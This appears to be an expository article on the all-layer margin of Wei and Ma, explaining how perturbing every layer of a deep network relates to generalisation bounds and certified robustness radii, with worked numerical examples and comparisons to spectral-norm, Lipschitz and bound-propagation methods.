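# The all-layer margin: measuring a deep network's robustness layer by layer and bounding its test error

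## Margins, robustness and generalisation in deep networks

The all-layer margin measures the robustness of a deep neural network's correct prediction as the size of the smallest set of perturbations, applied at all layers at once, that makes the prediction wrong. Wei and Ma (2021) proposed it in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification* to replace an older and simpler measure, the gap between the true class's score and the highest score among the other classes. That gap gives a straightforward guarantee about errors on new data for linear classifiers, but the guarantees are much worse for deep networks, mostly because of what the gap is divided by.

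### Scores, margins and distances

A classifier takes an input x, such as an image written out as a list of pixel values, and returns one score per class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. A deep network computes the scores in stages, called layers, each working on the output of the one before:

F(x) = f_k( … f_2( f_1(x) ) … )

The layers typically alternate between multiplying by a matrix of learned weights and applying a fixed function, the activation, to each number separately. A common activation, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions match the labels on n examples.

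Suppose a network gives an image the scores 3.1 for cat, 2.4 for dog and −0.7 for truck. If the image shows a cat, the output margin is 0.7, the true class's score minus the highest other score. If it shows a dog, the prediction is wrong, and Wei and Ma set the output margin to zero. The usual training objectives push the output margin up.

The robust radius is the size of the smallest change to the input that flips a correct prediction, measured in Euclidean length unless stated otherwise. It is in units of input, while the output margin is in units of score, and neither determines the other. Multiplying a network's final weight matrix by ten, for example, makes every output margin ten times larger but changes no predictions, so every robust radius stays the same.

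For a linear classifier, the robust radius can be computed directly from the output margin. Suppose the two classes are labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and the classifier predicts the sign of w·x for some weight vector w. The output margin on a correctly labelled example is y(w·x). Changing x by a vector of length r changes w·x by at most ‖w‖r, where ‖w‖ is the length of w, so the robust radius is the output margin divided by ‖w‖. When w has length 1, the margin equals the distance from x to the separating plane. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (Larsen and Schalburg, 2025) uses this normalisation.

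People often describe a deep network's margin as the distance an input must travel before its label flips, as Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) do in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*. That description is loose for anything but a suitably scaled linear classifier. The paper does give some evidence that inputs with larger margins still tend to be farther from a label flip. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, adding random noise to the 100 images with the lowest margins flipped 5.86% of the labels. The same noise flipped 0.04% of the labels on high-margin images. Random noise is a weak test of the robust radius, though, because the radius depends on the worst direction and a random direction is rarely close to it.

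### Guarantees about unseen examples

Test error is the probability that a classifier mislabels a new example from the same source as its training data. A generalisation bound is an upper limit on test error in terms of quantities measured on the training data and the network. It holds with high probability over the draw of the training set. A bound of 100% or more is vacuous because no error rate can exceed 100%.

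Holding back some data is a much easier way to get a guarantee on test error. The thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) gives the standard result: with m held-out examples, test error exceeds the held-out error by at most √(ln(2/δ) / (2m)), with probability at least 1 − δ. For m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this is about 1.4 percentage points. Margin bounds are therefore not needed just to estimate test error. The reason to study them is to learn which measurable property of a trained network goes with good performance on new data, and whether training could encourage that property directly.

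The held-out argument does not apply to the training set because training chose the classifier to fit those examples. The usual solution is uniform convergence, a guarantee that training error and test error are close for every classifier in some class at once, including the one training picks. The bound on the gap between the two errors depends on how rich the class is, and margins are one way to tighten it.

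### The linear bound

Suppose every input has length 1 and a linear classifier labels all n training examples correctly, with output margin γᵢ on example i. Then, as Wei and Ma state it, with high probability

test error ≲ (1/n) · √( Σᵢ (‖w‖ / γᵢ)² )

where ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor and smaller terms". Take a classifier of norm 2 with a margin of 0.5 on each of 10,000 examples. Each ratio is 4 and its square is 16. The sum is 160,000, its square root is 400, and dividing by 10,000 gives 0.04, a test error of 4% before constants.

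The formula does not include the number of weights. This is a large part of its appeal for deep learning, where networks routinely have more weights than training examples and can fit even random labels.

Wei and Ma point out that this version is stronger than the textbook one, which uses the smallest margin in the training set for every example. If 100 of the 10,000 examples have a margin of 0.05 and the rest have a margin of 0.5, the formula above gives about 0.056. The textbook version gives 0.40, about seven times as much, because of one per cent of the examples.

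Linear classifiers have a sharper bound, however. Building on results going back to the late 1990s, Larsen and Schalburg proved a bound that is tight up to constants and allows some training points to fall below the chosen margin. If the example is rescaled so that the classifier has norm 1 and the margins are 0.25, their expression is about 0.012 before constants. The constants differ, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the rates are. When every example has a sizeable margin, the error guarantee falls almost in proportion to 1/n rather than 1/√n.

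### Stretching and counting

Three tools recur in everything that follows, and small examples are enough to show how they behave.

The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Let A multiply the first coordinate of a vector by 3 and the second by 0.5. It stretches (1, 0) by a factor of 3 and no vector by more, so its spectral norm is 3. Let B multiply the first coordinate by 0.5 and the second by 3, so its spectral norm is also 3. Applying A and then B multiplies both coordinates by 1.5, so the product of the matrices has spectral norm 1.5, while the product of their norms is 9. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (Yi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) relies on the general rule that the norm of a product never exceeds the product of the norms. The norm of the product can be much smaller, as it is here, because the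 direction that one matrix stretches most need not be the one that the next matrix stretches most.

An interlayer Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of a later layer's output with respect to an earlier layer's output. Its spectral norm is the largest factor by which a tiny change at the earlier layer can grow by the time it reaches the later one, at a given input. In a ReLU network, the Jacobian is the product of the weight matrices between the two layers, with the weights on inactive units set to zero. With a ReLU between A and B, A maps the input (1, −2) to (3, −1), and the ReLU maps that to (3, 0), so small changes in the second coordinate no longer reach B. The Jacobian from A's output to B's output therefore has spectral norm 0.5, compared with 3 for B itself. At the input (1, 2), both units are active and the Jacobian is B. The Jacobian thus depends on the input, whereas the spectral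 norm of a weight matrix is a worst case over all inputs, including ones that never occur.

The covering number of a class of functions is the smallest number of functions needed to approximate every member of the class to a given accuracy. For example, take the class of functions that send x to wx, with both w and x between −1 and 1. The outputs of two such functions never differ by more than the difference between their weights. Every function in the class is therefore within 0.1 of one of the ten functions with w = −0.9, −0.7 and so on up to 0.9. Nine functions would not be enough, so the covering number at accuracy 0.1 is 10. It rises to 100 at accuracy 0.01.

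If a classifier has margins above 0.1 on its training examples, replacing it with its nearest neighbour on the list changes none of those predictions, and proving a guarantee for ten functions is much easier than proving one for infinitely many. A larger margin allows a coarser, and therefore shorter, list. The full proofs also have to handle unseen examples, which takes more care. The final bound depends on the logarithm of the covering number, so a class can be very large without weakening the bound much.

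### What depth does to the bound

A deep network has no single "classifier norm" to divide the margin by, and the undivided margin is not a reliable guide to performance on new data. Bartlett and colleagues showed this by training AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 once with the true labels and once with random ones. The second network must do badly on new data because random labels leave nothing to learn, yet the two networks' output margins had similar distributions. After normalisation, the distributions separated, and the random-label network's margins were generally smaller.

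Their normaliser, the spectral complexity R, is the product of the spectral norms of all the weight matrices times a correction factor that sums over layers. For ReLU networks and inputs of length 1, their theorem has roughly this form for any threshold γ:

test error ≲ (share of training examples with output margin at most γ) + R / (γ√n)

leaving out logarithms and a small term for the failure probability. If every training margin exceeds γ, the first term vanishes and what remains has the shape of the linear bound, with R in the place of ‖w‖.

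The product arises from how the proof builds its list of approximating functions. It approximates the first weight matrix, then the second given the first, and so on up the network. An error at the first layer passes through every later layer, and each layer can multiply the error by up to its spectral norm. To keep the final error small, the proof must therefore approximate the first layer more finely, by a factor equal to the product of all the later norms, which requires a longer list.

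Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, reached a similar result by a different method. They added random noise to the weights and asked how much they could add before the network's scores moved by a quarter of the margin. The more noise the network tolerates, the less precisely its weights need to be specified, and the smaller the bound. But their estimate of how far the scores can move again contains the product of spectral norms. The product does at least stay the same, as a normaliser should, when one layer's weights are doubled and the next layer's are halved, which leaves a ReLU network's outputs unchanged. Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that the final version of the Bartlett bound is strictly better than theirs.

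Ten layers, each with spectral norm 2, give a product of 1,024. With the margin still at 0.5 and n still at 10,000, this raises the bound from 0.04 to about 20, or 2,000%. Bringing it back to 0.04 would require about 2.6 billion examples, and each further layer of norm 2 would quadruple that number. The product grows more slowly when the norms are just above one, but fifty layers at 1.1 still give about 117.

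Holding the margin fixed is somewhat unfair, because a network with larger weights tends to have larger scores and so larger margins. In the AlexNet experiments, the product of norms kept growing during training, and dividing by the margin cancelled the growth. But margins need not grow as fast as the product of norms when layers are added. In a stack of copies of the A-then-B network from above, with a ReLU after each matrix, each copy multiplies the product of norms by 9 but can multiply the gap between two scores by at most 1.5. The normalised margin therefore shrinks at least sixfold per copy, even though the network only scales its inputs up.

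A better proof seems unable to remove the product of spectral norms for this class of networks and this kind of argument. Bartlett and colleagues proved that the standard measure of richness for networks whose spectral norms multiply to at most r grows at least in proportion to r. Nong and Ledent (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Sparse Connectivity*, object that such lower bounds leave open the case where the norms stay near one or the loss is bounded. This is a fair point, since error rates are bounded. Still, the result suggests analysing a different quantity instead of refining the proof.

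These 2017 bounds have since been superseded, but they were a real advance on earlier ones, which multiplied Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries). *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) shows that if each matrix stretches r directions by a factor of one, the number of examples those earlier bounds require still scales as r to the power of the depth. With r = 10 and five layers, that factor is 100,000. Using spectral norms removes this source of exponential growth. In 2019 Nagarajan and Kolter, and Wei and Ma in an earlier paper, went further and replaced the worst-case product with Jacobians and layer sizes measured on the training data, though this required complicated proofs.

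More recent work has not solved the general problem. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) claims rates exponentially tighter than those of norm-product bounds. But Nong and Ledent concede that their new bounds remain vacuous for large, deep networks, and say the same of every uniform-convergence bound that does not use a data-dependent starting point. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes norm-based bounds as generally vacuous and sometimes negatively correlated with how well networks generalise. Improving a bound's dependence on depth is therefore worthwhile, but does not by itself produce a usable error rate.

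Wei and Ma change the margin itself instead of searching for the right quantity to divide the output margin by. Their approach requires defining the all-layer margin, including which layers to perturb and on what scale. The margin must then be used to certify a radius within which no input change flips the prediction, and to bound test error, first on clean inputs and then on attacked ones. The remaining steps are to train networks so that the margin grows, and to test whether networks with larger margins make fewer mistakes on new data.

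## Defining the margin: which layers to perturb and how to scale the perturbations

Wei and Ma define a margin function broadly, as any function of an example and its label that is zero when the classifier gets the example wrong and positive otherwise. The output margin and the robust radius both qualify. Wei and Ma chose the all-layer margin from the many candidates because it makes a bound on test error easy to prove.

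### Margins at a single layer

The simplest choice is to perturb the network's input, where the margin is the robust radius. In *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016) bounded this margin from below using the Jacobian of the whole network. If the Jacobian's spectral norm is small everywhere near x, a small input change cannot close the gap between two scores. Their generalisation bounds do not depend on depth or width, as long as this norm stays bounded near the training examples. Wei and Ma object that the bounds depend exponentially on the dimension of the data manifold, roughly the number of independent ways in which realistic inputs vary. That number is presumably large for photographs, so the bounds avoid an exponential dependence on depth but may still be very large.

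A margin can also sit at a hidden layer, meaning any layer between the input and the scores. Keep everything up to layer l fixed, and find the shortest change to that layer's output that makes two class scores tie. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, trained networks to enlarge this distance at several hidden layers. The exact distance is intractable to compute for a deep network, as Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) point out in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*. Both papers therefore treat the scores as if they were linear around the current point:

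distance at layer l ≈ (score of class i − score of class j) / ‖gradient of score i − gradient of score j‖

The gradients are with respect to layer l's output. The cat image from earlier has scores of 3.1 for cat and 2.4 for dog. If the gradients of these two scores differ by a vector of length 3.5, the estimated distance is (3.1 − 2.4) / 3.5 = 0.2. The true distance may be larger or smaller, depending on how the scores curve. Elsayed and colleagues penalise an example by the amount its distance falls short of a target. A misclassified example has a negative distance, so its penalty is the distance back to the boundary plus the target distance.

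Hidden-layer distances depend on how the weights are scaled. Doubling one layer's weights in a ReLU network and halving the next layer's leaves the network's outputs unchanged but doubles the distances measured between the two layers. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) notes that such rescaling can make a hidden margin arbitrarily large without changing any of the model's classifications. Jiang and colleagues normalise their margins to offset this effect before using them to predict generalisation.

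It is also unclear which layers to measure. *Using noise resilience for ranking generalization of deep neural networks* (2020) notes that a predictor built from margins at several layers works reasonably well when all the networks have the same depth, but that its inputs are hard to choose when depth varies. The all-layer margin avoids this problem because it is one number for a network of any depth.

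### Perturbing every layer at once

Wei and Ma add a perturbation to the output of every layer. Write h₀ for the input x. A network with layers f₁ to f_k then computes, for i = 1, …, k,

h_i = f_i(h_{i−1}) + δ_i · ‖h_{i−1}‖

and its perturbed scores are F(x, δ) = h_k. Each δ_i is a vector with as many entries as the output of layer i. Its effect passes through all the later layers, which add perturbations of their own. The input itself stays fixed, so the first perturbation lands on the output of layer 1. The all-layer margin is the smallest combined size that produces an error:

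m(x, y) = min √( ‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δ_k‖² ), over all δ for which F(x, δ) does not predict y

If the network already misclassifies x, no perturbation is needed and m is zero. A tie between the true class and another class counts as an error.

For a linear classifier, which has one layer, the perturbed output is w·x + δ‖x‖. When x has length 1, the δ needed to cancel the output is as large as the output margin, so the all-layer margin m equals the output margin and thus extends it to deeper networks. The robust radius is the output margin divided by ‖w‖, so converting m into a distance in input space takes a further step.

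For any network, m is at most the smallest single-layer margin measured on the same scale, because perturbing one layer is a special case of perturbing them all. But m can be much smaller. Suppose a network takes a pair of numbers as input. The first two layers pass the pair on unchanged, and the third outputs the first number, whose sign is the prediction. At the input (1, 0), the output is 1. Bringing the output to zero by perturbing any one layer takes a δ of length 1, so all three single-layer margins are 1.

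Perturbing all three layers takes a smaller combined perturbation because the vector can turn gradually. A δ₁ of length 0.5 is enough to turn (1, 0) by 30 degrees, and a δ₂ of length 0.5 turns the result by another 30. The vector's first number is now half its length, so δ₃ = −0.5 cancels it. The combined size is √0.75, or about 0.87. With ten such layers, the same strategy gives an m of about 0.49, although every single-layer margin is still 1.

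Single-layer margins therefore don't capture fragility that builds up with depth. Wei and Ma also need to perturb all the layers together because their proof replaces every layer with an approximation at once.

### Why the perturbations have a scale

The factor ‖h_{i−1}‖ scales each perturbation to the size of the layer's input. Without it, a δ of length 0.1 would be large at a layer whose values are typically around 0.1 and negligible at a layer whose values run into the hundreds. The smallest perturbation that causes an error would then depend mostly on which layers happened to have small activations. With the factor, multiplying the input of a ReLU network without bias terms by ten multiplies every activation and every permitted perturbation by ten, so m stays the same.

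A chain of scalar layers shows what m measures. Each layer multiplies a single number by a positive weight, the input is 1, and the prediction is correct if the output is positive. As long as the running value stays positive, the perturbed output is

(w₁ + δ₁)(w₂ + δ₂) … (w_k + δ_k)

The output margin is the product of the weights. To flip the prediction, this product has to reach zero, so one of the weights must reach zero. Cancelling the smallest weight takes the smallest perturbation, so m equals that weight. With weights 2 and 3, the output margin is 6 and m is 2. With ten layers of weight 2, the output margin is 1,024, but m is still 2.

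Unlike in the previous example, perturbing several layers at once does not help here, because a single number cannot be rotated. The chain shows that m need not grow or shrink exponentially with depth, which removes much of the need for an exponentially large normaliser.

A weakness of the all-layer margin is that it depends on how the function is split into layers as well as on the function itself. If the chain's weights change from 2 and 3 to 4 and 1.5, their product is still 6, so the function is the same, but m falls from 2 to 1.5. The factor ‖h_{i−1}‖ does not prevent this, because it accounts for the size of a layer's input, not the size of the layer's weights.

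Wei and Ma deal with the problem through a more general norm. They give each layer a weight α_i and replace the root of the sum of squares with

‖( α₁‖δ₁‖, …, α_k‖δ_k‖ )‖_p

where the p-norm of a list of numbers is the p-th root of the sum of their p-th powers. Setting every α_i to 1 and p to 2 recovers the simple definition. Raising α_i makes perturbations at layer i more expensive. In the scalar chain, m becomes the smallest value of α_i·w_i, whatever p is.

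Large α_i can make m as large as one likes, but the bound on test error divides a sum of layer complexities by m, and in the general version with p = 2 each layer's complexity is also multiplied by its α_i. A layer's complexity scales with the size of its weights, so for the chain it is reasonable to treat each layer's complexity as equal to w_i. With every α_i set to 1, the ratio of the weighted sum to m is (2 + 3) / 2 = 2.5 for the first version of the function and (4 + 1.5) / 1.5 ≈ 3.7 for the second. Setting each α_i to 1/w_i makes every α_i·w_i equal to 1, so m is 1, the weighted sum is 2, and the ratio is 2 for both versions. No other choice of α_i gives a lower ratio.

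The best α_i depend on the trained network, but the bound requires them to be fixed before the training data are drawn. Wei and Ma therefore prove the bound for a grid of values, with each α_i doubling from one grid point to the next, and divide the allowed failure probability among the grid points. Some grid point is always close to the best choice, and using the grid adds only a small term to the bound. After this optimisation, the bound depends on the product of each layer's complexity and the network's sensitivity to perturbations at that layer. Moving a factor of two between layers doubles one of these quantities and halves the other, so their product stays the same.

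Choosing the α_i does not remove every effect of the split. The same function has a ratio of 1 when written as a single layer of weight 6, and at least k when written as k layers. In this example, though, the ratio grows linearly with the number of layers, not exponentially.

One could instead scale each perturbation by the length of the layer's own output. Every chain of positive weights would then have m = 1, however the weights were divided up. Wei and Ma use this scaling in their training algorithm. In their theory they scale by the length of the layer's input, which relates the perturbations to changes in the layer's function.

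Wei and Ma treat a network with r weight matrices as 2r − 1 layers, alternating between matrix multiplications and activations. In the general norm, setting α_i to infinity for the activation layers rules out perturbations there. This can only raise m, since fewer perturbations are available. It adds no penalty in the proof, because an activation such as ReLU has no learned parameters, so the class of functions allowed at that layer has a single member and the logarithm of its covering number is zero. The network bounds use this version of m, with perturbations only after the linear layers.

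### Perturbing weights instead of activations

For a fully connected layer, perturbing the output is almost equivalent to perturbing the weights. If the layer receives h and its weight matrix changes from W to W + E, the output changes by Eh, whose length is at most the spectral norm of E times ‖h‖. In Wei and Ma's scaling, this is a perturbation δ whose length is at most the spectral norm of E.

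The reverse also holds. For any δ, let E be the matrix whose entry in row a and column b is δ_a·h_b / ‖h‖. Then Eh = δ‖h‖, and the spectral and Frobenius norms of E both equal ‖δ‖. So if a fully connected network is perturbed only after its linear layers, with α_i = 1 at each of them and p = 2, then m is the Euclidean length of the smallest change to all the weights that flips the prediction on this example. Wei and Ma draw this connection more loosely, describing m as a notion of sharpness, a measure of how stable the prediction is around the current model.

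The match is imperfect because a change to the weights affects every example, while m allows a different perturbation for each one. A convolutional layer also applies the same small filter at many positions in an image, so changing the filter affects the output at all of them, whereas perturbations of the layer's output can differ between positions.

Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, work directly with weights. They fix a target for the network's scores and ask for the smallest change to one weight matrix that achieves it. If the later layers are locally invertible, the target scores determine how the perturbed layer's output has to move. For a single example, the smallest change then has Frobenius norm

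(distance the layer's output must move) / (length of the layer's input)

The denominator is Wei and Ma's scaling factor, which here follows from the algebra. In the chain with weights 2 and 3, the second layer receives 2 and outputs 6. To bring that output to zero, the second weight has to change by 6 / 2 = 3, which is its full value. With several examples, the formula replaces the division with a pseudoinverse of the matrix of layer inputs, because the same weight change has to work for all of them.

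Evans and Tanner checked the formula on a five-layer network that sorts points in the plane into four classes. The computed minimum change needed to flip the prediction was 0.421 at the first layer and fell to 0.104 and 0.105 at the last two. They then retrained one layer at a time to flip the prediction, with a penalty on the size of the change. With a light penalty, every layer produced a flip, with changes 1.3 to 3.9 times the minimum. With a heavier penalty, only the last two layers produced flips, with changes of 0.110 and 0.112. The changes at the other three layers stayed below their minima.

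This is a good match, but the computed minimum applies to one target, in which the top two scores just barely change places and the others stay the same. A smaller perturbation could flip the prediction by moving the other scores too, so these figures are not quite single-layer margins. The invertibility condition is also restrictive. ReLU discards information about negative values, so the formula applies to a ReLU network only where the relevant units are active both before and after the change. Where a network pools several values into one, the method gives only an upper bound on the minimum.

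Evans and Tanner found no closed formula for changes to several layers at once, but they prove that allowing changes in more layers never raises the minimum. The proof uses the same argument that shows m is below every single-layer margin.

In *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) instead fix the maximum perturbation, letting every entry of a weight matrix change by at most ε, and bound how much the gap between two classes' scores can shrink. For a change at one hidden layer, their bound multiplies ε by the summed absolute values of the layer's input, a norm of each later hidden layer's weights, and the summed absolute differences between the two classes' final weights. For changes at all layers, they sum one such term per layer. Because changes at earlier layers can also enlarge a layer's input,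 they compute those inputs with the weights increased by ε.

The scalar chain shows how loose this bound can be. Keep the weights 2 and 3 for the true class, and add a second class whose final weight is 0. The gap between the scores is 6. If every weight can change by ε, the true class's final weight can drop to 3 − ε while the other rises to ε, so the first tie occurs at ε = 1.5. The bound of Tsai and colleagues is 3ε + 2ε(2 + ε), which reaches 6 at about ε = 0.71, so it guarantees the prediction for less than half the range in which it is safe. In deeper networks, the bound again contains a product of norms, with the weaknesses it had in the older generalisation bounds. Evans and Tanner similarly say that these bounds are far less precise than their own because the bounds assume the worst case at every layer.

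For changes to several layers, Evans and Tanner offer a simpler lower bound. Let L be the largest rate at which the scores can change as the weights change, with the input fixed. Any weight change that flips the prediction then has Euclidean length at least

output margin / (√2 · L)

The √2 appears because the change can lower one score while raising another. This bound covers any architecture and any combination of layers, so for a fully connected network it is also a lower bound on m. L is difficult to find because, strictly, it has to hold for all the weights between the original and the changed ones. A deep network's output is built from products of weights, so no single rate holds everywhere. For trained nonlinear networks, Evans and Tanner estimate L from the derivatives at the current weights, so the result is a useful estimate but not a proven bound.

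The problem disappears when only one layer of a linear network changes, because the scores are then linear in that layer's weights. L is at most the length of the layer's input times the spectral norm of the product of all the later matrices. Evans and Tanner tested this case on a ten-layer linear network of width 32. They switched the label of one of 1,000 training points and retrained either a single layer or the first k layers together, penalising the size of the change. Retraining more layers together gave a smaller change. For single layers, the change was never smaller than the lower bound, and the two varied similarly from layer to layer. Retraining also had to fit the other 999 points, so the changes are probably larger than flipping one prediction requires.

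This lower bound still deteriorates exponentially with depth in the worst case, but in the experiment it stayed much closer to the measured changes than that scaling suggests. It uses the norm of the matrix product rather than the product of the norms. In a nonlinear network, the interlayer Jacobian replaces the matrix product. The output margin, the Jacobian norms and the lengths of the layers' inputs can all be computed from a single example, and Wei and Ma use the same quantities to bound m.

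## Turning the margin into a certified robustness radius

The all-layer margin m measures perturbations inside the network, not changes to its input. A proved lower bound on m still gives a certified radius, a distance within which no input change flips the prediction. The conversion needs one more number, the Lipschitz constant L₁ of the first layer. This is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. For a linear layer, it is the spectral norm of the weight matrix. The result is

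robust radius ≥ m · ‖x‖ / L₁

and it follows from the definition of m in a few lines.

### The proof

Suppose the network classifies x correctly, and let x′ be any input that flips the prediction. Perturb only the first layer, by

δ₁ = ( f₁(x′) − f₁(x) ) / ‖x‖

The perturbed first layer outputs f₁(x) + δ₁‖x‖, which is f₁(x′). The later layers have no perturbations of their own, so they do exactly what they would do if the input were x′, and the final scores are F(x′). Those scores give the wrong class, so this δ is one of the candidates in the minimum that defines m. Hence m is at most its size:

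m ≤ ‖δ₁‖ = ‖f₁(x′) − f₁(x)‖ / ‖x‖ ≤ L₁ · ‖x′ − x‖ / ‖x‖

Rearranging gives ‖x′ − x‖ ≥ m‖x‖ / L₁ for every x′ that flips the prediction. If x has length 10, L₁ is 2 and m is at least 0.05, no input change shorter than 0.25 can cause an error.

Certifying a radius requires a lower bound on m. Searching for perturbations that flip the prediction can't provide one, because any it finds give only an upper bound on m, and it may miss smaller ones. Wei and Ma prove a lower bound for networks with smooth activations, which can replace m in the formula. A simpler first-order estimate of m uses only the output margin, the Jacobian norms and the lengths of the layers' inputs at x. It ignores how the derivatives change away from x, so it isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound.

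Attacks on the input have the same limitation. Robust accuracy at radius r is the share of test examples that a network classifies correctly and whose robust radius is at least r. Certified accuracy uses the certified radius instead, so it can't exceed robust accuracy. Accuracy under a particular attack is at least as high as robust accuracy, since the attack may miss the worst case. *LiST* (2026) therefore uses certified accuracy as a lower bound on robust accuracy and accuracy under attack as an upper bound.

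### Where the certificate is tight and where it is loose

For a linear classifier, the certificate is exact. The margin m is y(w·x)/‖x‖ and L₁ is ‖w‖, so the formula gives y(w·x)/‖w‖, the distance from x to the separating plane.

With two scalar layers, the certified radius is a less reliable estimate of the true radius. If the weights are 2 and 3 and the input is 1, m is 2 and L₁ is 2, so the certified radius is 1. This is the true radius, since the prediction changes only once the input falls to zero. Swapping the weights leaves the function and m unchanged but raises L₁ to 3, so the certified radius drops to 2/3.

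The weighted version of m fixes this case. If we multiply the length of each perturbation at layer i by α_i, the same proof gives a radius of m‖x‖ / (α₁L₁). Setting each α_i to 1/w_i makes m equal to 1 and restores the exact answer for either order. A certificate applies to one trained network and one input, so we can choose the α_i after training, without the grid of values that the bound on test error requires.

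Depth causes a larger loss. For example, a network might have ten linear layers that act on a pair of numbers. Odd layers multiply the first number by 2 and the second by 0.1, and even layers do the reverse. The two outputs are the scores of two classes. Every two layers multiply both numbers by 0.2, so the whole network only shrinks its input. At (1, 0) it predicts the first class, and the nearest tie is at (0.5, 0.5), so the robust radius is about 0.71.

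The second layer gives an upper bound on m. It receives (2, 0) and outputs (0.2, 0). Shifting this output by (−0.1, 0.1) produces a tie, which the other eight layers preserve. The shift has length 0.141 and the layer's input has length 2, so δ₂ has length 0.071 and m is at most 0.071. Since L₁ is 2, the certified radius is at most 0.035, even if m is known exactly. Spreading the perturbation over all ten layers shows that m is at most 0.032, which lowers the bound on the radius to 0.016.

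The gap arises because m allows internal perturbations that no comparably small input change can cause. To produce the same shift at the second layer, the input must change by a length of 0.71, ten times the length of δ₂. Dividing by L₁ loses another factor of two, because the formula uses the first layer's maximum stretch for every change. In this network, a large enough input change can reproduce any internal perturbation, but when a hidden layer has more units than the input has coordinates, most vectors at that layer do not correspond to any input.

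Forbidding perturbations after the first layer raises the certified radius slightly, to 0.05 in the ten-layer example. The proof still holds because it uses only δ₁, and the single-layer margin at the first layer replaces m. This margin is never smaller than m, so m would never give a better certificate if both were known exactly. The reason to perturb every layer is the bound on test error.

The certificate from m is still far larger here than the usual one based on spectral norms, which divides the output margin by √2 times the product of the norms. The output margin is 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, and the product is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so the usual certified radius is about 2 × 10⁻⁷. In this network m is at least about 0.016, so its certificate is tens of thousands of times larger.

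The order reverses when no layer stretches anything. The earlier ten-layer network passes a pair on unchanged and finally outputs its first number. At (1, 0), the output and the product of norms are both 1, so dividing the output by the product gives the true radius of 1 (with a single score, there is no √2). But m is about 0.49, and so is the radius it certifies. This matters for the comparison with current practice because the networks researchers now build for certification are close to this kind.

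### Certificates from the whole network's Lipschitz constant

The √2 formula comes from Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. Let L be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. An input change of length r then moves the vector of scores by at most Lr. This closes the gap between two scores by at most √2·Lr, so the prediction is safe for any change shorter than

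output margin / (√2 · L)

Evans and Tanner's bound for weight changes has the same form, and the √2 arises for the same reason, but here L limits the response to changes in the input.

The guarantee is deterministic and takes very little compute per input. L has to be computed only once for a trained network, and each input then takes a single forward pass. However, computing L exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is efficient in general, so the usual substitute is the product of the layers' constants.

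Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated how loose this substitute is. In a small network trained normally, the product was about 40 times the largest gradient they could find, and the median certified radius was only 0.012. They then trained the same architecture but added √2·c·L to the score of every wrong class before computing the loss, where c is the radius they wanted to certify. The factor of 40 fell to 1.42, and the median certified radius rose to 1.02. This exceeds 0.97, the median length of the input changes that made the normally trained network misclassify. So most of the looseness came from the weights that normal training produced, and training differently could remove it.

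On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, the handicap lowered a 16-layer network's accuracy from about 98.3% to 96.4% but raised its accuracy under an attack of length 0.5 from 21% to 55%. The median certified radius was only a little above 0.029, far smaller than one might expect from the attack results.

Later work mostly fixes L in advance. If every weight matrix is orthogonal, and so preserves lengths, and every activation has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, then so does the whole network. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) sort the constructions into three groups. Some add a penalty that pulls the matrices towards orthogonality, some compute each matrix from unconstrained parameters with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix, and some restrict the training steps so that the matrices stay orthogonal. The penalty makes the matrices only approximately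 orthogonal, while the other two approaches can enforce orthogonality exactly.

A comparison on one CIFAR-10 image shows why the output margin alone does not certify robustness. A standard 56-layer network had an output margin of 10.2, but moving the image by about 0.07 reduced that margin to zero. A network with Lipschitz constant 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same image.

This approach doesn't yet extend well to transformers. Standard attention layers multiply functions of the input together, so no single constant limits how fast their output can change. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

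### Bound propagation and exact verification

A verifier checks whether any input within a chosen radius flips the prediction. Complete verification always either proves that the prediction is safe or produces a counterexample. This problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which makes complete verification impractical for large ones.

Bound propagation is an alternative that takes less computation but may fail to give an answer. For each layer, it computes a region guaranteed to contain every value the layer could produce. If the true class has the highest score everywhere in the final region, the prediction is safe. The simplest regions use one interval for each number in a layer's output.

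Intervals give the exact robustness radius for the ten alternating layers above. If each input coordinate can change by up to r, the first score is at least 0.00032(1 − r) and the second is at most 0.00032r, so the prediction cannot change for any r below 0.5.

This example makes interval bounds look tighter than they generally are, because its layers never mix the two coordinates. Suppose instead that one layer computes a + b and a − b, and the next adds the results to get 2a. If a and b each lie between −1 and 1, the intervals after the first layer run from −2 to 2, so the final interval runs from −4 to 4. The true range is only −2 to 2. The final interval is too wide because the intermediate intervals don't capture the fact that a + b and a − b cannot both be large. Tighter methods track more complicated convex regions, but they require more computation, which grows with the size of the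 network.

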